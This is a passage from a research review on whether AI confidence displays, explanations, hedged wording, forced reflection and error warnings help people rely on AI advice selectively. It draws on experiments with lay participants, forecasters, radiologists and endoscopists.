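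Li and colleagues' experiment fits the same explanation. In both studies, people picked up the AI's general level of confidence. That level was too high for most people judging incomes, but it suited the novices who saw the cautious display better. The calibrated display did not make the novices clearly worse, perhaps because their confidence was already so extreme.

### Was it only a general shift toward caution?

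The novices might have moved all their judgments toward 50%, or they might have learned which cells are hard and become less sure about those. Only the second change would improve discrimination.

The researchers described each person's judgments with a formula:

log-odds that the cell is a blast = α × log-odds of the person's judgment + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, the judgments are too extreme. β measures whether someone's probabilities are generally too low or too high, and it was small in this experiment. The average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in the underconfident group. The average stayed at 0.28 in the calibrated group and rose only from 0.29 to 0.33 in the group that saw labels.

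Ignoring β, when people judged a blast 90% likely, the actual chance was 65% if α was 0.29 and 77% if it was 0.55. People in the underconfident group improved considerably but were still much too sure. If all they did was move their judgments toward 50% by the same rule, they would now give about 76% to a cell they would once have put at 90%.

Most of the evidence points to such a general shift. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Discrimination rose from 0.058 to 0.068 in the underconfident group, but this gain exceeded the calibrated group's by only a small and uncertain amount (0.008, 95% interval −0.001 to 0.017).

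The researchers also ran an unplanned analysis. They used the formula to correct each person's judgments for being too extreme, separately before and after the AI. If someone had only moved every judgment toward 50%, the correction would undo the change and leave the judgments as spread out as before. If the person had learned to tell easy cells from hard ones, the corrected judgments would be more spread out. They were slightly more spread out after the AI, but by about the same amount in every group, including the one that had seen no probabilities. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

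A general shift in confidence therefore explains most, perhaps all, of the improvement, although the experiment can't rule out a small gain in discrimination. Similarly, in the older training studies, feedback on people's performance lowered their confidence without teaching them to spot their mistakes. The AI display is easier to provide than that feedback because nobody has to measure each learner's miscalibration first.

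But if people learned only to be less sure, a simple instruction might have worked as well. No group was told that beginners on this task are usually overconfident and should move their answers toward 50%, so it is unclear how much more the AI's probabilities helped than that advice would have. The final test also took place in the same session, and the preprint doesn't show whether the improvement would last or carry over to other tasks.

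### Describing the model or teaching the learner

A display that describes an AI accurately can thus do little to improve people's judgment of their own confidence, and a display that does improve it can lead to worse decisions. An underconfident AI may help learners be usefully cautious, but users will reject more of its right answers, as people did in the city experiment. The preprint contrasts its result with that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who improved people's decisions by making an AI look more confident.

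The two aims are hard to separate when someone is learning on the job. A trainee who reads blood samples with an AI's help needs to know how reliable the AI is for today's patient and to learn how reliable they are on their own, for when the AI is unavailable.

The preprint recommends keeping the calibrated probability available as a separate number and openly labeling any number adjusted for teaching, which would avoid deceiving people by secretly distorting confidence. An honest label would be easy to write in this case. The network had learned to predict an adjusted average of skilled annotators' judgments, so a developer could present its original output as an estimate of how sure such people would be. Novices might learn less from a number with that label than from one they take to be the AI's own confidence, but nobody has tested this.

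Li and colleagues suggest adapting the AI's confidence to the user, for instance by giving overconfident people a less confident AI. The system would first have to find out who is overconfident, and learning from an AI's probabilities was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Calibrating people directly

Another approach is to correct the user's confidence rather than the AI's. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three experiments on predicting incomes.

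In the first study, 94 people answered each question, stated their confidence, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. About half of them also saw the AI's calibrated confidence. Seeing it did not make their answers more accurate or their own confidence better calibrated. It reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance.

The second experiment compared three ways of calibrating the confidence of 241 people who worked without an AI. Some had to say why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence, some could bet coins on their answers, and some received feedback on their confidence beforehand. People who gave reasons or received feedback were better calibrated than a control group, but those who placed bets were not. Yet the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the reasons and feedback groups rated theirs. Giving reasons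 was more tiring, so the researchers chose feedback for the last experiment.

In that experiment, 57 people first completed a feedback session with 20 cases. After each case they learned the right answer and whether their confidence had matched it, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Another 60 people did only a few practice cases. Both groups then judged 20 new cases with an AI that showed calibrated confidence.

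People who had received feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident, as they should according to the argument for calibrated AI. They also underrelied on the AI less and gave more right answers, but they did not overrely on it any less.

However, going with the more confident side can lead to the wrong answer. In the first experiment's test set, the calibrated AI was right six times when it was unsure and wrong once when it was confident, so its confidence was misleading in seven of the 20 cases. In the last experiment, people who had received feedback made more errors than the others on such cases, and fewer on the rest.

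The improvement in underreliance may also have little to do with confidence. People in the feedback group had seen the right answers to 20 cases, and their first answers were 78% accurate, which was better than the other group's and slightly better than the AI's 75%. Ma and colleagues measured underreliance without regard to people's first answers, so people who started with more right answers would score better even if they treated the advice the same way. A stricter measure, accuracy in the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, showed no significant difference between the groups.

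*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a follow-up study, casts further doubt on whether the feedback helps. All 159 participants received feedback on their confidence over 20 cases and then judged 20 more, some with an AI and some without. Those without an AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated than during the feedback phase. This does not strictly contradict the earlier experiment, which compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. If people learn most of what they can from the first few pieces of feedback, some of the improvement would already have happened during the feedback phase.

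Accuracy rose among people who had an AI, and those who answered before seeing its advice also became better calibrated than people without one. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people copying the AI's answers and confidence too closely instead of weighing its advice. Someone who copies every answer and confidence level from a calibrated AI will appear just as calibrated without knowing anything about their own reliability.

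## Do explanations, wording or prompts to think help?

People can learn from a calibrated AI's confidence that an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, but they still have to work out whether it is wrong. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations, putting the AI's doubt into words, and making people think before they accept an answer.

Explanations, different wording and prompts to think could each reduce overreliance just by making people trust the AI less. Suppose people accept 80% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a new display lowers these shares to 60% and 40%, overreliance falls, but people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it lowers them to 78% and 40%, people are relying on the AI more selectively.

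### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether showing people an AI's explanations helps more than showing its confidence alone. The 1,626 participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people, getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. For the reviews, the researchers calibrated the AI's confidence.

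One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words supporting that answer were also highlighted. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so people relied on the AI more, but not more selectively.

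Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried varying the explanations with the AI's confidence. The display highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median, and only for the AI's choice otherwise. This was a sensible place to raise doubts, because seven of the AI's eight errors were in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often on these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves and catch the one confident error.

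Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues analyzed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. About 5% of those who had seen explanations said they had used them this way, while 22% of the whole sample mentioned the AI's confidence. Every group with an AI saw its confidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much showing it helped.

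### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed because they saved people too little work. Reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question. People who don't want to make that effort will accept the AI's answer, with or without an explanation.

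They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and for some groups it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Participants practiced with feedback but got none during the main task.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), but reduced it in large ones (50 × 50), which took much more effort to solve alone. If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer to about a sixth of what they were without it. People also gave more right answers overall in the large mazes. Their reliance must have become more selective, because the AI was usually right and a general loss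 of trust could hardly have improved their answers.

The other studies changed the costs and benefits of checking:

- Written directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same path but were harder to follow. People who saw them overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
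- People overrelied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- In a final study, people chose between a larger reward for solving mazes without explanations and a smaller one for solving them with explanations. They gave up more of the reward for explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

A calculation shows how this account applies to confidence. Participants earned about $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. Suppose a large maze takes a minute to solve, checking a highlighted path takes ten seconds, and a right answer earns 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching its errors is worth 10 cents per maze on average. Solving every maze from scratch takes 20 cents' worth of time, which is more than that gain. Checking the path takes about 3 cents' worth, and solving the mazes where the AI turns out to be wrong adds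 another 4 cents on average. The total is about 7 cents, so checking is worthwhile, but it would not be if a right answer earned only one cent.

If the AI also showed calibrated confidence, people would know when to check its answers, and a good explanation would make checking quick enough to be worthwhile. At 95% confidence, the chance to catch an error is worth only 2.5 cents on average, which is less than even the quick check costs. At 60%, it is worth 20 cents, and the check and any necessary solving cost about 11. An overconfident AI that reported 95% on every answer would lead a sensible person to skip checks that were worth making. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not display confidence, so nobody has tested this combination on their mazes.

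Vasconcelos and colleagues' account can explain Bansal and colleagues' results, but only in hindsight. They suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save much effort, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. It may matter just as much that a path through a maze wall proves the AI is wrong, whereas highlighting the word "delicious" in a beer review doesn't show whether the AI is right. An explanation that is easy to read but looks equally good for right and wrong answers would not help people choose between them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were "perfect" in a way that real ones are not.

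### Explanations of puzzles and arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that explanations helped on one task but not on another. In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could revise their answer at each step.

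The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%, and accuracy was 49% after the explanation. People's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.7 to 3.6) but rose to 3.8 after the explanation. The increase and the sample are both small, but the change is undesirable because people became surer without being right more often. The explanation may have failed to raise accuracy because translating it from words back into shapes was about as hard as solving the puzzle.

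In another experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
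| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations led people to follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was higher than the AI's 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had not helped either. Each was a one- or two-sentence argument for the option it accompanied, right or wrong. Readers may be able to spot a mistake in an AI's own reasoning toward a wrong answer that a polished argument would hide, but this is only a guess. With 20 people per group and ten questions, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

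The table is also a poor test of confidence displays. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so people who saw those probabilities had little reason to doubt the answers.

Explanations might also help people judge their own knowledge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations made people better at judging what they knew and deciding what to delegate. According to Koch, explanations help in this way when they make it easy to see how the person's reasoning differs from the AI's.

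### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots usually answer in sentences, without a number for their confidence, so readers have to infer it from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three language models' confidence in their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models', and it also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The models' ordinary explanations therefore left out useful information about how reliable their answers were.

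Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers but no better at telling them apart, according to Koch's summary of experiments with 301 participants.

Steyvers and colleagues then applied a rule to responses they had already collected, selecting the type of explanation for each answer according to the model's confidence. With matched explanations, people's confidence in the answers was much better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The evidence for better separation was very strong for two models and moderate for the third. The improvement was selective, because people became surer of the right answers relative to the wrong ones. But it was an improvement in people's beliefs about the AI, and it may not carry over to their own decisions.

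Matching words to confidence is harder than it sounds, because people don't read verbal doubt as a smooth scale. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, recorded how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
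| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgments per phrase, and small differences mean little. The large gap is between answers that began with "I'm not sure", which nearly everyone ignored, and plain answers with no statement of confidence, which most people accepted. An AI that is 50% sure may have trouble finding a phrase that people take to mean 50%. If it says "I'm not sure", people will treat the answer as almost worthless, although an answer with an even chance of being right can be very useful to someone who has no idea.

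### Hedging everywhere or in the right places

If a hedge makes people ignore an answer, it matters which answers include one. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people answers to medical questions with or without expressions of uncertainty. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with its answers.

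Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that first-person hedges improved accuracy, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) instead describes the study as showing that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. If the abstract is right, first-person hedges did more than reduce reliance across the board, though they did not eliminate overreliance.

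Poelitz and colleagues tested whether the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece to an AI, which can see the available pieces and has to pick the right one. The person can't see which piece the AI has placed. The 210 participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each recorded move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

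One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague. A second group also saw an accurate description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth groups saw the description and, on some moves, a hedge. In the third group, the researchers themselves added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, hedges appeared whenever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty. The fifth group saw the original messages and the board.

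| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) | Right decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 | 42 |
| Plus description | 79% | 57% | 22 | 56 |
| Plus description and well-placed hedges | 74% | 36% | 37 | 67 |
| Plus description and the AI's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 10 | 54 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 | 68 |

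(The last column is a calculation that counts accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one as a right decision.)

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description let them compare the piece with what the person had asked for, a low-effort check of the kind Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend. It led people to accept fewer wrong moves without changing how often they accepted right ones. Well-placed hedges made people even more selective, and about as good at telling right moves from wrong ones as people who could see the board.

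Compared with the description alone, the AI's own hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. These differences were not statistically significant, but they look like a general loss of trust. When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges help only when they are accurately targeted. Their experiment supports this, but it compares two extremes. At one extreme, the AI hedged only on wrong moves, which no real AI could do. At the other, 69% of the AI's own hedges were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have been almost as accurate. On these moves, the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. A model that was moderately good at telling its right moves from its wrong ones would fall somewhere in between.

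The last column of the table can also mislead, because the AI was wrong so often that someone who rejected every move would have made 64 right decisions. With an AI that bad, almost anything that reduces trust looks useful. The difference between the two acceptance rates is a better guide to how people would do with a more accurate AI.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, studies typically find that current language models give higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one in 70–85% of comparisons. The paper illustrates this with a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

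Hedging raises the same problem. Out of 100 answers, such a model might have to hedge on 38 of its 75 right answers to cover 23 of its 25 wrong ones. Readers who ignored every hedged answer would avoid 23 errors but lose 38 right answers. Since 62% of the hedged answers would be right, checking them would be far better than rejecting them. A hedge that says what to check, or comes with an easy way of checking, might therefore help more than "I'm not sure" alone.

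### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and doctors use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with a simulated AI. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

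Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. Others had to choose first and could then revise their choice, as in the human-first design. A third group waited 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of those two also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. A sixth group had no AI.

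The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary designs, including the one that showed confidence. But people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct suggestions. Much of the effect was therefore a general drop in reliance, and the evidence that people became more selective is weak.

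On the cost-benefit account, forcing makes blind acceptance more burdensome without making checking easier. People who have to wait 30 seconds may use the time to think about the meal, but they get no new way of telling whether the AI is wrong. Giving people more time when an AI was unsure did little by itself in the anchoring experiments, perhaps for the same reason.

People gave the worst ratings to the forcing designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would tend to pick one that encouraged overreliance.

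Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they like effortful thinking, benefited more on average. Forcing designs may therefore help least with people who are reluctant to check an AI's answers.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes less effort than a forced pause, but it applies to every answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on warnings. Participants classified fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60:40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

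In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
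|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasizing errors works better than emphasizing accuracy. On average it did, but the difference between the two messages was not statistically significant. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the AI's 60 samples, where people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read neither message.

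The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI gave advice. People with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it. Once the AI was removed, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never had an AI, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, which weakens the evidence for this benefit.

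The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples where the AI was right. But most people could classify these samples correctly by looking at them, so someone who ignored the AI completely would have done just as well. We therefore can't tell whether the warnings made people check the AI's answers more carefully or distrust it in general. On a task where people needed the AI's help, a warning could easily lead them to reject some of its right answers, as happened in the city experiment when researchers told people that their AI was overconfident.

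People also seem to have known, without being told, that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who read neither message estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than any other group. They needed to know which samples to be careful with. Confidence calibrated separately for each kind of sample would have shown them, but no group saw the AI's confidence.

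## Does the effect hold in forecasting and medicine?

In many of the experiments so far, online participants did tasks they had never trained for, such as sorting invented tissue samples. Forecasting and medicine are harder tests, because forecasters can't check an AI's answer until the outcome is known, and doctors have years of experience that may conflict with the AI's advice.

### A careful and an overconfident forecasting assistant

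*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a careful adviser against an overconfident one. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of December. They had to consult an AI assistant at least once and could use it as often as they liked.

Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then a new OpenAI model, with different instructions. The careful version was instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. It had to start from base rates, adjust for the case at hand, avoid both over- and underconfidence, and often give a range. The other version was instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group used an older, much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

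The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo for their own forecasts. The table shows how far those forecasts were from the truth, followed by the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so that they can be compared across questions.

| Quantity | Careful AI's own forecast | Overconfident AI's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: careful AI | People's error: overconfident AI |
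|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Price of a dollar in rubles | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
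| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without Bitcoin | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Compared with the control group, the average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, yet its users did better than the careful assistant's users on three of them.

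The Bitcoin question strongly influenced this result. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The overconfident assistant's users made this mistake less often, and they were more accurate mainly because they gave bigger numbers. Their median answer was about 100,000 times the other groups' median.

In an analysis without this question, the careful assistant reduced people's error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). This fits the idea that a careful adviser helps more. There is a plausible reason to leave the question out, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to do so only after seeing the data. With five questions left, one more odd result could also change the comparison again.

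### What the control group leaves open

Even the overconfident assistant reduced people's average error, but the control group makes it hard to judge how much calibration matters. That group used a weaker model that gave no numbers, so the comparison mixes the quality of the advice with the benefit of having a number at all. For example, someone who has no idea how many planes are flying on a given day will gain a lot even from an estimate that is 46% too high.

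The medians support this explanation. The researchers used medians, which are less sensitive to wild guesses than averages are, to measure how well each group did as a crowd. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant. Compared with the control group, the overconfident assistant lowered the average error but nearly doubled the median-based error. This could happen if it kept some people from giving absurd answers but moved the others away from reasonable ones.

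No group worked without an AI, so Schoenegger and colleagues can't rule out that people would have done better alone, although they think this is unlikely.

The experiment also did not isolate calibration. The two sets of instructions changed both the accuracy of the assistants' forecasts and the confidence behind them, and the researchers did not measure whether the careful assistant's ranges contained the true value as often as they should. Participants gave a single number for each question and did not say how sure they were, so their forecasts may have improved while their overconfidence stayed the same or grew, as it did among people who saw language models' answers in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

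### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

The evidence from medicine is more precise because researchers have compared doctors' use of an AI's probabilities with what Bayes' rule requires. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first released in 2023, studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The main analysis covers two of these: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

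The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most radiologists read 15 cases under each of the four combinations, in random order. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

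The AI was accurate enough to help. It gave a higher probability to a patient with an abnormality than to one without it in 85% of comparisons, and 78% of the radiologists scored lower. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have reached 88%.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' answer, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their error by 4%.

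The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

A low-confidence output should do little harm to someone who reads it correctly, because they will rely on their own judgment instead. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and understands the AI can't do worse on average by seeing its output. The losses therefore show that radiologists were making some kind of mistake.

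### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more general version of the rule for multiplying odds introduced earlier:

log-odds of final estimate = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own estimate

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply the odds of an abnormality. Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both this evidence (b) and the radiologist's own assessment (d). The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The researchers call this form of underreliance automation neglect.

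For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 30%, and independent evidence from the AI should multiply the odds by 4. Bayes' rule gives 63%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would move only to 40%.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct probability. The best-fitting model of radiologists' judgments also included a tendency to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

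A radiologist might notice a faint shadow and estimate a 60% chance of an abnormality that affects 10% of patients, while an AI that has analyzed the same shadow reports 40%. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so if the AI has no other evidence, the radiologist's estimate should hardly move, and it might even fall because the AI's estimate is lower. But if the radiologist treated the AI's output as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 6, because 40% is well above the 10% base rate, and raise the estimate to 90%. Even with the low weights from the study, the estimate would rise to 69%.

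A person can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still adjust too far, or in the wrong direction, in a particular case. The researchers estimate that radiologists adjusted their assessments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, which increased their error by about four percentage points. In another 25%, they adjusted in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, they adjusted in the right direction but possibly too far, and their error rose by about three points. Averaged across all cases, these changes nearly cancel out.

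Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister how they would estimate and test this model, and its estimates depend on how well the radiologists' stated probabilities captured everything they knew. But the main finding, that uncertain AI outputs made radiologists perform worse, comes directly from the experiment. It also held when the researchers corrected for miscalibration in the radiologists' probabilities and when they used other definitions of the correct answer.

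Calibrating the AI better would not remove the second error. A calibrated 40% means that about 40% of the patients who get that output have the condition, but a radiologist can't tell from it how much of the evidence behind it is new to them. In their card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. That would address the problem more directly, but nobody has tried it on these X-rays.

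Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the cases instead. They calculate that it would usually be best to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to check only about half of the cases for cloudy areas in the lungs, mostly without the AI. The calculation assumes radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. If training corrected the two errors, it would be best for radiologists and the AI to handle many more cases together.

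Some radiologists may need that training less than others. About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier argument that people need to know their own reliability to make good use of an AI's.

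### Endoscopists who noticed the AI's hesitation

Another experiment with specialists had better results. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists watch 504 short videos of growths in the colon and decide whether each growth was an adenoma, a kind that can turn into cancer. The correct answers came from laboratory analysis of the tissue. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists judged the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on the screen.

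The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with AI advice. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while incorrect advice cut those odds roughly in half. Less experienced endoscopists gained more than the experts.

The AI did not state a probability. It analyzed the video continuously, and its label could switch between "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no prediction" and "analyzing". Endoscopists seem to have taken a steady label as a sign of confidence and a changing or missing one as hesitation. They rated how confident the AI seemed in each case, and these ratings were informative:

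| | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, by how confident it seemed | 67% | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Endoscopist switched to the AI's answer, by how confident it seemed | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |
| Endoscopist right without the AI, by their own confidence | 64% | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| Endoscopist switched to the AI's answer, by their own confidence | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |

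(The switching rates cover only cases in which the AI disagreed with the endoscopist's first diagnosis.)

Reverberi and colleagues describe this as "Bayesian-like" behavior, because endoscopists gave more weight to whichever side was more reliable. The table supports this better for the AI's confidence than for the endoscopists' own, since even those who had been very confident switched in 60% of disagreements. Their decisions may also have affected how they rated the AI's confidence, because someone who has just accepted an answer may remember the AI's confidence as higher.

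### Why did the two groups differ?

The results differ partly because the researchers applied different standards. Reverberi and colleagues tested whether endoscopists' reliance on the AI moved in the right direction as confidence changed, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much radiologists should have changed their assessments. Endoscopists could adjust in the right direction and still give the AI much too little or too much weight.

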